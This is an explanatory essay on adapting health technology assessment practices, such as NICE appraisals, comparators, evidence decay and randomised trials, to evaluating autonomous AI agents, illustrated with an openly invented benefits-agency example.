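# Using health technology assessment methods to appraise autonomous AI agents

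## What health technology assessment does and why it might suit AI agents

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured appraisal of whether a medicine, device, test or other health technology is effective, and whether it is worth its cost compared with current practice. A health service with a fixed budget cannot buy everything that works, so someone has to compare the options. According to *The HTA context*, an introduction from the Guidelines International Network (GIN), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, first described the method in 1976, and more than 30 countries now use it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these assessments. It reviews the evidence on a product, estimates what the National Health Service (NHS) would spend and what patients would gain, and publishes a recommendation, which sometimes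 obliges the NHS to pay for the product.

Public services outside health now face a similar choice about AI, with less guidance. Regulation and guidance are limited for many possible uses of AI in the public sector, according to a Latest Health News summary of *Care and consideration* (2026), a report that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, wrote with NICE. HTA is an obvious place to look for a method because its practitioners have spent decades judging products that companies are eager to sell. But most published work on HTA and AI concerns AI in health care, so applying the method to a tax office or a benefits agency means reasoning by analogy, which works better for some steps than for others.

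### Licensing and assessment

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and devices, and it checks that they are safe, properly made and effective for their stated purpose. An HTA body asks whether the health service should use the product in place of what it does now. NICE can reject a new blood-pressure drug that is licensed as safe and effective because an old drug works as well and costs far less.

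The MHRA and NICE can make their decisions on the same day while each keeps its own standards. *Get medicines to NHS patients earlier via the MHRA-NICE aligned pathway* (UK government, 2026) describes an optional scheme that times the two decisions to coincide, which should bring new medicines to patients three to six months sooner. NICE still depends on the regulator, because under its appraisal manual (NICE, 2022, last updated in March 2026) it will not publish final guidance until a product has UK approval and a known price. However, NICE may compare a new drug with a treatment that is not licensed for the patients in question, provided that NHS doctors routinely use it, because the new drug would displace that treatment.

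People often confuse the decision to license a product with the decision to recommend it. *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (ICT&health, 2026) reported that in December 2026 NICE recommended CaRi-Heart, an AI program that identifies raised risk of a heart attack up to ten years ahead. The British Heart Foundation announced the same news under the title *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026), and most readers would take "approved" to mean licensed.

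The confusion matters more for a general AI agent, because there may be no licence. Software that sorts benefit claims is not a medical device, so the MHRA does not regulate it. NICE can usually assume that another body has examined a product's basic safety, but an appraiser in a benefits agency would have to assess safety as well as answer the HTA body's question.

### One appraisal from start to finish

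NICE's most common procedure is the single technology appraisal, which covers one product for one use. NICE says this takes about 38 weeks from the formal start to published guidance, or about 47 if the committee has to consult on a draft.

Health technology assessment starts with choosing a topic. In 2024, NICE set up a prioritisation board that decides which devices and digital products most deserve attention. The board includes clinical and social care advisers and lay members.

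During selection, NICE normally also drafts a scope, which sets the question before anyone debates the evidence. According to *The scope*, a chapter of the manual, it should cover the patients, the technology and the setting where staff will use it, the comparators (the current practices it might replace), the outcomes that matter to patients, the costs, and the period over which to count them. Stakeholders normally have 28 days to comment on a draft. The Department of Health and Social Care then formally refers the topic to NICE, according to *How we develop technology appraisal guidance*. The company cannot renegotiate the final scope when it plans its evidence.

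The company then has eight weeks to submit all relevant evidence, published and unpublished. If it sends an economic model, NICE must be able to run the model and read its code. Patient groups, clinicians and NHS managers can also send statements. NICE's *Developing the guidance* describes a somewhat different route for devices and software. Companies answer requests for evidence, and outside academics build the assessment from a systematic review of the literature, the companies' data and expert advice. NICE would presumably use this route for an AI agent if it ever appraised one.

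Those academics form the external assessment group, which NICE commissions from one of a small number of university centres. In a medicine appraisal, the group spends about nine weeks reviewing the company's submission. It checks the trial analyses, questions the assumptions and may alter the company's model to see whether the conclusion still holds. The company can correct factual errors in the group's report, but the group remains responsible for the content. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an outside team that has the vendor's raw test results and can rerun the tests under conditions the vendor did not choose.

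Around week 29 an independent committee meets, partly in public, to discuss the report and hear from clinicians, patients and the people who buy services for the NHS. If the committee plans to reject the product, or to restrict its use more tightly than its licence does, NICE publishes draft guidance, takes comments for about four weeks and calls the committee back. NICE skips this stage if the committee recommends the product without extra restrictions. Stakeholders who took full part in the appraisal then have 15 working days to appeal. They can appeal on three grounds: that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable in the light of the evidence.

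NICE monitors its guidance after publication, and may leave it unchanged, amend it, send it back to a committee or withdraw it.

Other health systems use the same kind of assessment differently. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee rates how much benefit a new medicine adds over a comparator. Insurers then use that rating to negotiate the price, while patients already have access to the drug. Canada's Drug Agency sends recommendations to public drug plans, which make their own funding decisions. Since January 2025, EU member states have carried out joint clinical assessments of new cancer medicines and advanced therapies, but each country still makes its own decisions about value, price and funding.

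### What each decision obliges a service to do

In 2024 NICE cut the number of ways it words a recommendation from 33 to four, which it now uses across its guidance on medicines and health technology. The four wordings express five different decisions, because "can be used" carries a legal duty in some programmes and not in others. The duty applies only in technology appraisals and in highly specialised technologies, a smaller programme for treatments of very rare diseases.

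| Decision | NICE's wording | What the service must do |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated | "Can be used", in technology appraisal or highly specialised technologies guidance | Fund the product and make it available, normally within three months |
| Recommended | "Can be used", in other guidance | Consider the advice; it may decline |
| Conditional | "Can be used" during a managed access or evidence generation period | Keep to the time limit and the plan for collecting evidence; a dedicated fund pays for medicines, and nobody has a duty to fund devices or software |
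| Only in research | "More research is needed" | Confine use to research, with no duty to fund it |
| Rejected | "Should not be used" | Keep the product out of routine use |

The mandate is unusual in public administration. NICE's *What is technology appraisal guidance?* explains that the NHS must pay for a recommended treatment, but a patient receives it only if the doctor responsible thinks it right for that patient. A benefits agency has no obvious counterpart to that doctor. If a ministry ordered every office to fund an agent, it would also have to decide whether the caseworker, the office manager or the claimant could refuse its use on a given claim.

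Mandates seem to change what services do. Use of hybrid closed loop systems, which measure blood sugar and adjust insulin automatically, rose from 36% to 62% among children and young people with type 1 diabetes, and NICE credits its appraisal for the increase. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened anyway.

NICE has already applied the milder decisions to AI. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), it allowed four programs into the NHS while their makers gather more evidence. The permission lasts two years and depends on further regulatory approvals, and NICE restricted a fifth program to research, according to pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE*. In October 2026, NICE issued a draft recommendation for five programs that mark possible cancers on prostate scans, with a plan for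 generating evidence, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026).

By contrast, NICE's *Recommendations* on software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays called for more research on all 13 products it named. NICE explained in *Information for the public* that it was unclear how well the programs identify abnormal features and whether moving some X-rays up the queue leads to faster diagnosis and treatment. Ministers have since announced that they are pressing ahead with chest X-ray AI across the NHS, as Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported in 2026. How far this contradicts NICE depends on which products hospitals buy and who pays for them, since NICE left room for research funding and company funding. Still, an HTA body whose advice is not mandatory should expect politicians to decide for themselves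 when to act.

### Agents and locked tools

Each of these AI products does one job. NICE describes the fracture programs in *The technologies* as standalone software for analysing X-ray images. The software marks the image, and a clinician decides what to do. Many such tools are also locked, which means the same image gives the same result until the maker releases a new version.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human prompting. Typically, a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, then uses the result to choose the next one, until the agent reaches the goal or stops.

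A hypothetical benefits agency decides 200,000 disability claims a year. A caseworker spends about three hours on each claim, and one decision in twenty is wrong. A vendor offers an agent that would read each claim, look up the applicant's records, write to the applicant for missing documents and draft a decision for a caseworker to sign. When an X-ray program fails, it misses a fracture on one image, and a radiologist may catch it the next morning. The agent, by contrast, could pull up the records of a different person with the same name, write to the wrong address, receive no reply and draft a refusal for failure to respond. Every step after the first would look reasonable to the caseworker checking it.

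AI agents differ from the AI devices NICE has assessed in more than their autonomy. All 17 of the AI evaluations NICE had published by the time of its 2026/27 plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, concern medical devices. According to the plan, NICE's guidance already covers some autonomous devices, including tools for detecting skin cancer. Such a tool makes one fixed kind of judgement without a doctor, whereas an agent makes a chain of judgements whose length and content nobody can predict. The same agent might also handle disability claims in one office and staff rotas in another.

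Public bodies, including NICE, have meanwhile begun to adopt general AI tools without anything like an appraisal. Under the same plan, all NICE staff will receive generative AI tools and training during 2026/27, in steps it calls scan, assess, pilot, scale and embed. This is a sensible way to manage a rollout, but it has no stated comparator or external assessment group. In late 2024 the UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. An external assessment group would want to know what similar officials achieved without Copilot, and what the Copilot users did with the time they reported saving. Both cases involve assistants that mostly respond to requests. A closer match to the invented agency came in January 2026, when Anthropic announced that the British government had chosen it to help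 build an agent for the GOV.UK website, starting with support for people looking for work.

### Four practices and one assumption

NICE appraises AI products because, according to its statement on AI, the health system needs "a clear signal" about their effectiveness and value. Managers in other public services need the same signal, and four HTA practices seem most likely to provide it.

Comparative effectiveness is how much better or worse outcomes are with a technology than with its comparator in ordinary use. To measure it, the benefits agency would compare how many decisions are correct with the agent in place and with caseworkers alone. The agent's score on a vendor's test would not be enough to establish this difference.

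Conditional approval lets a service use a promising product for a limited time while collecting specified evidence. The agency might set an error rate that would end the trial, then try the agent in ten offices for a year.

Surveillance after adoption means collecting evidence of harm or failure once the product is in use, and acting on it. Some failures will be too rare to appear in any trial of reasonable size, but with 200,000 claims a year, even a rare failure affects many people.

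A cost-effectiveness threshold is the most that a payer will normally spend for one extra unit of benefit. HTA bodies have a common unit of benefit, usually a year of life in full health. The benefits agency has no agreed unit, and would need one before it could decide whether an extra correct decision was worth £50 or £500.

All four practices depend on the product staying stable enough for evidence about it to remain true. HTA rarely has to state this assumption for medicines, because a tablet sold this year contains the same molecule as the tablets in a trial ten years ago. The assumption is already less secure for software, and NICE has adapted a little. When newer versions of a product appear and the guidance still holds, NICE may publish a technical supplement that gives facts about them without assessing whether they perform as well as the old ones. If a product changes too much for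 NICE to update its guidance, NICE withdraws the guidance. These arrangements work when new versions are few and clearly labelled.

General AI products may meet neither condition, because they can behave as "a configurable and evolving service rather than a fixed intervention", as Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) put it in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*. If the benefits agency followed NICE's timetable, the vendor would submit its evidence by week 9 and the committee would meet in week 29. If the vendor replaced the underlying model in week 20, the committee would be weighing evidence about an agent that the agency could no longer buy. A conditional trial would have the same problem, though it would be harder to notice, because a year of data might mix results from several different agents under one product name. Staff watching for harm could mistake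 the effects of a bad update for normal monthly variation. The price per correct decision would also combine the error rate of an earlier version with the bill for a later one.

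## Defining what is being appraised and what it is compared with

An appraisal opens with a scope, which usually follows the PICO template (population, intervention, comparator and outcomes). For a new blood-pressure drug, the population might be adults whose blood pressure stays high on one medicine. The intervention is the drug at its licensed dose, the comparator is the second medicine that doctors normally add, and the outcomes are strokes, heart attacks and side effects. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion, since a drug may work better than a placebo but worse than the medicine already in use.

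Reports of economic evaluations often give little detail on how the analysts chose the population and the options, according to *Problem Structuring in Economic Evaluation*, a methods chapter that draws on its author's own experience.

The benefits agency could use the same template. Its population might be new disability claims from working-age adults, excluding renewals and appeals. The scope would also name groups for whom the agent may perform worse, such as people who apply in a second language. The intervention is the agent with its settings and the staff who check it, and the comparator is the way caseworkers decide claims now. The outcomes would include wrongful refusals, wrongful awards and how many weeks applicants wait.

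In its manual for devices and software, NICE asks for outcomes that matter to the decision, whether or not evidence on them already exists. This rule is very important for an agency buying an AI agent, because vendors tend to have plenty of test scores but few counts of people wrongly refused. NICE also asks what benefit the product should bring over current practice, how it would achieve this, and what changes to staffing or infrastructure it would need. The benefits agency's vendor promises cheaper decisions with few extra errors.

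All figures for this agency are invented. Each of its 200,000 claims a year costs £60 in caseworkers' time. To prepare the scope, senior staff re-decide a random sample of old claims and find that 8% were decided wrongly, compared with the 5% managers had assumed. A claim decided with the agent costs £40, including £10 for the agent and £30 for assurance (testing, security and monitoring) and human checks on a sample of decisions. The agency would save £20 a claim, or £4 million a year.

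The agent would also make more mistakes than the caseworkers. The agency's analysts estimate a 70% chance that its error rate would be 0.5 percentage points higher and a 30% chance that it would be 2.5 points higher. The average increase is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.1 percentage points, or 2,200 more wrong decisions a year, but under the analysts' assumptions the true number is either 1,000 or 5,000.

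### What counts as the agent

The fullest attempt to rework HTA for products like this is a February 2026 report that Hill and colleagues wrote for NICE's Decision Support Unit, a methods group based at the University of Sheffield. They searched three research databases and the websites of regulators and HTA bodies, and reviewed 37 documents in full. Of these, 17 were guidance or policy papers and 18 were peer-reviewed studies or reviews. Only two, both preprints, reported early evidence on highly autonomous systems. The report's recommendations for agents therefore rest mostly on reasoning from other technologies, and NICE has no duty to adopt them.

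Hill and colleagues define "frontier AI" as AI whose effects on care, cost and risk depend on how a service configures, integrates and governs it, and which can change meaningfully after deployment. The size of the model is not a criterion. An assistant built into patient records qualifies because its effects depend on which records it can read, whether clinicians must approve its drafts and whether it can trigger further steps. The benefits agent would clearly qualify too. The definition excludes a locally installed program that flags a possible collapsed lung on an X-ray and has rare, controlled updates.

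Such a product has no fixed form to appraise, a problem that Hill and colleagues call intervention instability. The vendor may update the model, and the sources the product draws on, the instructions that shape its output, its safety controls or its place in the staff's work may also change. The product can keep its name throughout, and the service that bought it may make some of these changes itself. HTA bodies have faced a milder version of this problem with redesigned services, whose results depend on local delivery, but AI products change more often and less visibly.

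To remedy this, Hill and colleagues propose a structured specification covering the model, the software that coordinates its steps, the sources it consults, its prompt templates, its safety filters, its users, its human supervision and its links to other systems. For an agent, they would add which tasks it carries out alone and where a person must confirm its actions. The specification should also state which tasks are out of bounds. The benefits agency's version might look like this.

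| What to fix | Entry for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated release, the company that hosts it and its settings |
| Instructions | The full standing instructions, including how to treat conflicting medical reports |
| Data access | The applicant's own claim file and medical evidence, and nobody else's |
| Tools | Record search, letter templates and a payment calculator |
| Permitted actions | Request documents and prepare decisions for issue; no power to change bank details or handle appeals |
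| Degree of autonomy | Works from application to decision without prompting, but hands the claim to a caseworker if the applicant does not reply |
| Human checks | Caseworkers review a random sample of decisions before the agency sends them, with 30 minutes for each |

The limits on data access and autonomy would make a mix-up between two people with the same name less likely to lead to a refusal.

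A product name is not enough to identify the model version an agent uses. *AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026), a scheme for describing health-care agents, distinguishes between the role a model plays in an agent, the published model that fills that role, and the deployment that runs. The deployment has its own provider, version, access date and settings, so two offices could use the same published model and still be running different agents.

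Researchers seldom record this much. Li and Tao used a language model to score 279 papers on health-care agents for completeness. The model rated 84.6% of them incomplete on the agent's design and running environment, but only 25.8% incomplete on evaluation. Readers can therefore usually find out how an agent scored, but much less often exactly which agent was tested. The percentages are rough because the papers came from two existing surveys and a language model scored them, but the gap is large.

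Human checks belong in the specification because they partly determine how many errors reach the public. Hill and colleagues recommend that NICE treat the people and the AI together as the intervention. Their example is a documentation assistant that drafts notes for a clinician to edit and sign. Another hospital might let the same system fill in the patient's record and start follow-up steps unless someone overrides it. Evidence from a hospital where clinicians sign every note would be a poor guide to the risks in one where they do not.

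The benefits agency faces the same choice. The vendor first offered an agent that drafts decisions for a caseworker to sign. Reading every file closely enough to sign responsibly would use up much of the £20 saving. If caseworkers check only a sample, the agency keeps the saving, but most applicants receive a decision that no caseworker has read. The agency should treat full review and sampled checks as two interventions, with separate error rates and costs, even though the vendor sells them as one product.

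### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Evidence decay is the loss of relevance that occurs when the product in use no longer matches the one researchers evaluated. Evidence about medicines also decays as rival treatments appear and doctors see different patients, but with AI the intervention itself changes too.

AI models are often out of date by the time research on them is published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication, and the median for journal articles was 395 days. In 35 of the studies, at least one of the model families already had a successor, and only seven studies gave a version precise enough to identify what the researchers had tested. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so the figures do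 not describe the whole field, but they suggest that a committee relying on journal articles would often be reading about models that were about a year old.

The best available estimate of the speed of decay for a deployed agent comes from a single company. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026, and Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with the firm's log of changes. Reliability changed materially even between logged releases. The log could not capture every change, because a vendor can alter the model it serves under a fixed name.

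Zhang and Esposito then worked out how long an evaluation stays useful. Let P₀ be the variance of the estimate of the agent's reliability just after an evaluation, and q the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. After s weeks the variance is P₀ + qs. The evaluation stops being useful when this reaches D², where D is the size of a change the firm would care about, so its useful life is s = (D² − P₀)/q weeks. They set D to the largest difference they had seen between releases and got a useful life of about five weeks.

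If the five-week estimate for the benefits agent is roughly right, a committee meeting twenty weeks after the vendor's submission would be judging evidence that had expired more than three months earlier. But the estimate is imprecise and depends on a few abrupt changes in one agent. That agent also became more reliable, so old evidence would have understated its reliability. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), a paper on AI governance, also describes decay as often sudden rather than steady. If so, a fixed review date could fall just before an important change.

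Some findings also last longer than others. Iacono distinguishes how old a model is from whether a claim is still current, noting that an accuracy score may be out of date after the next release, while a finding about how people trust or adopt AI may hold for years. The benefits agency could reasonably reuse a two-year-old study of how carefully caseworkers check drafts, provided that the drafts still look much the same, but it should be much more reluctant to reuse an error rate of the same age.

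Hill and colleagues recommend that NICE tie its guidance to a named version, configuration and scope of use, and state in advance which changes would reopen it. They describe a triage system that flags high-risk patients for a clinician to review. If a clinic later lets the system book appointments by itself, the guidance should no longer apply, even if the model is the same.

Read strictly, this would be hard to apply, because guidance tied to a single version of an agent would lapse every month if the vendor updated the agent monthly. The agency could pay the vendor to keep an old version running, but it would forgo improvements and might miss security fixes. It seems more workable to keep the tools, permissions and human checks the same and let the model change within tested limits, provided that someone has agreed the tests beforehand.

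Hill and colleagues sort their twelve recommendations into three tiers by how easily NICE could adopt them. In their executive summary, the easiest are justifying the comparator, modelling costs over the product's life, treating people and AI together as the intervention, and requiring fuller disclosure. The middle tier contains tying guidance to a version, planning how evidence will transfer to NHS settings, conditional recommendations, and a short AI checklist. The hardest are the structured specification, plans for controlling change, a full account of implementation costs, and building NICE's own expertise. In their longer discussion, they keep only the comparator and lifecycle costs in the easiest tier, and do not rank disclosure, the checklist, or treating people and AI as one intervention.

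In this ordering, a middle-tier recommendation depends on one in the bottom tier, because NICE cannot tie guidance to a configuration that nobody has described. Hill and colleagues rank the specification low because companies do not yet provide the information in any standard form. A benefits agency may be better placed than NICE to get this information, because it is the customer and can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor fills in the table.

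### One agent with many uses

NICE appraises a medicine separately for each indication, meaning each condition and group of patients it is meant to treat. A drug that prolongs life in lung cancer needs another appraisal for bowel cancer, because the patients, the alternative treatments and the size of the benefit all differ. NICE normally takes a medicine's indication from its licence. Devices and software can often serve several purposes, so NICE chooses which to include in the scope by considering the likely benefit to the NHS, the areas of unmet need and the complexity of the evaluation.

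The same applies to an agent. Hill and colleagues point out that evidence for one use may not hold for another, even when the system has not changed. An agent that decides new claims well might handle appeals badly, since an appeal depends on what the first decision-maker got wrong. The comparator would also differ, because more experienced staff deal with appeals.

But staff might find thousands of uses for a general agent, whereas a medicine usually has only a handful of indications. If each use needed its own 38-week appraisal, the agency would never catch up, and most uses would be too small to justify the effort. Managers would either forbid useful work or, more likely, allow it without appraisal.

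Appraising each use separately also misses costs and risks that belong to the agent as a whole. The agency pays for one licence and one security review, and a single flaw could expose every office that uses the agent. If each appraisal included the full licence cost, few uses would look affordable, but if every appraisal left it out, the agency would never count it. NICE's approach to scanners used for many conditions is a partial precedent. The scope can define a broad category of patients and consider costs or radiation exposure that affect them all, but leave out what happens to each patient after the scan, so the committee learns much less about the benefit to particular patients than about the scanner itself.

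A compromise would be to group uses by what is at stake. NICE's voluntary *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated 2022) classifies products by intended purpose and sets higher evidence standards where the risk is greater. Tier A covers systems that save money or staff time but have no measurable effect on individual patients. Tier B covers communication, health diaries and general advice on healthy living, and tier C covers products that inform or guide care, diagnose or treat. Software that assigns non-clinical staff belongs in tier A, but a triage system that uses patients' data to guide their care belongs in tier C.

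By analogy, the benefits agency might let managers approve rota planning after a brief check, ask for modest evidence before an agent answers general questions from the public, and reserve full appraisal for anything that affects whether a person is paid. A weakness of this approach is that an agent can move up a tier without any new software. For example, an office manager who gives the rota agent access to claim files has created a new use. The tier should therefore depend on the data an agent can access and the actions it is allowed to take, not on the product. Low-tier uses can also influence high-stakes decisions. If an agent that only summarises medical reports leaves out a diagnosis, a caseworker may refuse the claim in good faith.

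### Choosing the comparator

NICE normally compares a product with established practice, which can mean doing nothing if the NHS currently does nothing. Hill and colleagues found that AI evaluations often use something else, such as another algorithm or old records that do not reflect real clinical decisions. The agency has five plausible comparators for its agent. The agent costs £40 a claim and would get 9.1% of decisions wrong on average. These figures and those for the alternatives are invented.

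| Comparator | Cost per claim | Wrong decisions | Yearly effect of choosing the agent instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without AI | £60 | 8.0% | Saves £4.0m, with 2,200 more wrong decisions |
| Caseworkers using chatbots informally | £50 | 8.6% | Saves £2.0m, with 1,000 more wrong decisions |
| Caseworkers with simpler software | £52 | 7.0% | Saves £2.4m, with 4,200 more wrong decisions |
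| A cheaper agent | £36 | 9.3% | Costs £0.8m more, with 400 fewer wrong decisions |
| Last year's agent | £42 | 9.9% | Saves £0.4m, with 1,600 fewer wrong decisions |

Unaided caseworkers are the obvious comparison, if they really are unaided. Hill and colleagues, citing Canada's Drug Agency, note that some clinicians already use general AI tools without their employer's approval. In practice, the choice is then often between letting staff use AI as they please and setting rules for that use. In the table, the saving is half as large when staff already use chatbots informally, because that use provides part of it.

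NICE's reason for accepting unlicensed drugs as comparators also applies to practices the agency never authorised, since the agent would displace what staff actually do, though the agency might hesitate to use such a practice as its benchmark. If caseworkers paste medical records into a public chatbot, the privacy risk should count against the comparator. The agency would first have to find out how common the practice is, and staff may not admit to it, so an anonymous survey would probably work better than asking managers.

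NICE also normally excludes the product under assessment from the comparator for a device or software, even if some hospitals already use it, because including it would blur the difference the committee wants to measure. This rule is harder to apply to agents. A chatbot that helps with wording is a different product from an agent that decides claims, so it could stay in the comparison. But if several offices had already bought the agent without telling headquarters, the agency would have to leave them out when it measured current practice.

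The vendor is unlikely to suggest simpler software. A program that spots missing documents when the applicant submits the form would, on these figures, cost less than unaided caseworkers and prevent some of their mistakes. The agency should probably want it whatever it decides about the agent. Compared with caseworkers using this program, the agent saves £2.4 million instead of £4 million and adds 4,200 wrong decisions instead of 2,200. If the scope listed only unaided caseworkers, the appraisal would attribute to the agent savings that the agency could have had without it.

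Compared with a cheaper rival, the agent would cost the agency £0.8 million more and avoid 400 wrong decisions, which is £2,000 for each one avoided. That may be a good reason to prefer one agent to the other, but it doesn't show whether the agency should use either.

The new agent looks best when compared with last year's agent, because it is both cheaper and more accurate, but it still makes more mistakes than the caseworkers do. Vendors tend to compare a new release with the previous one. An agency that accepted this comparison could admit a weak agent on trial and then approve each successor for being better than the one before. A NICE rule would prevent this. A product that NICE has recommended only under managed access, while evidence is still being gathered, does not count as established practice and cannot serve as a comparator.

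The rule helps only while the agent is being trialled. If the agency adopts the agent fully, in a few years current practice will be the previous year's agent, and many of the caseworkers who could decide a claim unaided may have left. To keep comparing the agent with humans, the agency would have to keep giving some claims to caseworkers alone and pay the extra £20 for each.

The agency's scope should list all five comparators and then use evidence to narrow the list. Suppose its survey finds hardly any use of chatbots, nobody sells suitable simpler software, the cheaper agent fails a security review, and no office has used an agent before. The remaining comparator is the caseworkers, who cost £60 a claim and get 8% of decisions wrong.

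## Measuring whether the agent improves on current practice

The benefits agency has estimated that the agent would get 9.1% of decisions wrong, against 8% for its caseworkers. HTA bodies would want to see how it reached that estimate. They give most weight to randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the new treatment. With enough patients, this makes the groups alike in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a difference in results probably comes from the treatment. Studies that compare groups formed another way, such as the patients of two hospitals, count for less because the groups may have differed from the start. Studies of one hospital before and after a change usually count for less again, and expert opinion counts least. Committees do not apply this order rigidly, since a careful study of 50,000 ordinary patients can be more useful than a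 trial of 60 unusual ones.

A surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about, as blood pressure stands in for strokes. Surrogates give quicker and cheaper answers, but they can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular beats. An assessor will accept a surrogate more readily if, across several trials, the treatments that improved it most also helped patients most. A plausible mechanism or a correlation among patients, both of which supported the use of the heart drugs, is weaker evidence.

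### Benchmark scores as surrogate outcomes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and a vendor's benchmark score is a surrogate for the quality of decisions in the office. Hill and colleagues make a similar comparison, warning that an AI system can do well on technical measures and still bring no overall benefit, for instance because it speeds up one step but creates more investigations and checking elsewhere.

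Researchers have tested the link between benchmark scores and useful work most directly in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and automatic tests decide whether an AI system's code passes. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 pieces of AI-written code as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. They were also strict with human-written code, accepting only 68% of the samples that the projects had in fact adopted. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written code was still, on average, 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

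This comparison disadvantages the AI in one respect, because a human programmer would normally revise the code after a first rejection. The study's newest model also dates from 2025. Benchmarks can understate ability too because, as OpenAI has pointed out, tests written for one fix may reject a valid alternative.

Scores are even less informative when the public has to use the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or any source they liked. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. Many users left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions. The models' scores on medical exam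 questions were largely uncorrelated with these results, and simulated users did better than real ones. All three models are now old, but people applying for disability benefits will also leave things out, and a benchmark built from complete files would not show how well the agent handles missing information.

A single score can also hide the most serious failures. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for web agents that gives zero to an agent that declines to answer and also to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Under that scheme, a benefits agent that passed a difficult claim to a caseworker would score no better than one that posted medical records to the wrong address. The paper also cites an analysis in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness and only 5% measured behaviour over time.

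Some newer benchmarks imitate professional work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work. Those four did not form a distinct group, because the models that did well on them were mostly the ones that did well on everything. Under some statistical methods, a more detailed summary of the scores predicted results on the four slightly better than a single index did. An agency should therefore not treat a high score on a professional-work test as independent confirmation of a high score on a general one. Zhu compares scores only with other scores, so the analysis can't show how well any of them predicts performance in an office. Agent benchmarks also concentrate on work outside the areas where most jobs and economic value lie, according to *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World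 Work?* (2026).

Researchers need trials that measure both a surrogate and the real outcome to find out whether improving one improves the other, and few trials of AI do this. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Expert reviewers rated the notes written with AI help as clearly better on diagnosis and treatment planning. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8%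 higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, evaluated an almost identical tool by having physicians rate 5,666 visits, and they found fewer errors with the tool. A committee that had only that study would probably have expected more benefit from the tool than the trial later found.

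*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 105,934 Swedish women were randomised to have their scans read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. An earlier analysis of the trial found 29% more cancers with AI, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But detection is a surrogate outcome, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance.

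On this evidence, the benefits agency can reasonably use benchmarks to choose which agents to test, but it should not convert a score into an expected error rate.

### Choosing what to randomise

The agency could run a trial in several ways, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Design | How it would work | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise claims | A computer sends each new claim to the agent or to a caseworker | Staff who deal with both kinds of claim may change how they work |
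| Randomise caseworkers | Some caseworkers check the agent's decisions while others decide claims alone | Colleagues swap advice, and the trial needs more claims |
| Randomise offices | Whole offices use the agent or carry on as before | Offices differ, and the agency may have too few of them |
| Stepped rollout | All offices start without the agent and adopt it in random order | Other changes over time can look like effects of the agent |

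Managers tend to like a stepped rollout because every office eventually gets the agent. Statisticians can adjust for trends that affect all offices, such as a winter rise in claims. A model update halfway through is much harder to adjust for, because the offices that joined late will have used only the new version.

Whatever the agency randomises, it must decide what result would count as success. The vendor promises only that extra errors will be few, which suits a non-inferiority trial, a test of whether the new option is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Gommers and colleagues set a margin of a 20% increase in interval cancers. Their confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the AI passed. The earlier analysis had found that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

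The agency should hesitate to copy that margin. A 20% increase on an error rate of 8% is 1.6 percentage points, or 3,200 more wrong decisions a year. The right margin depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and how much money the agent saves. The agency should publish the margin before anyone sees the results, because otherwise managers who want the saving will be tempted to choose one that the agent meets.

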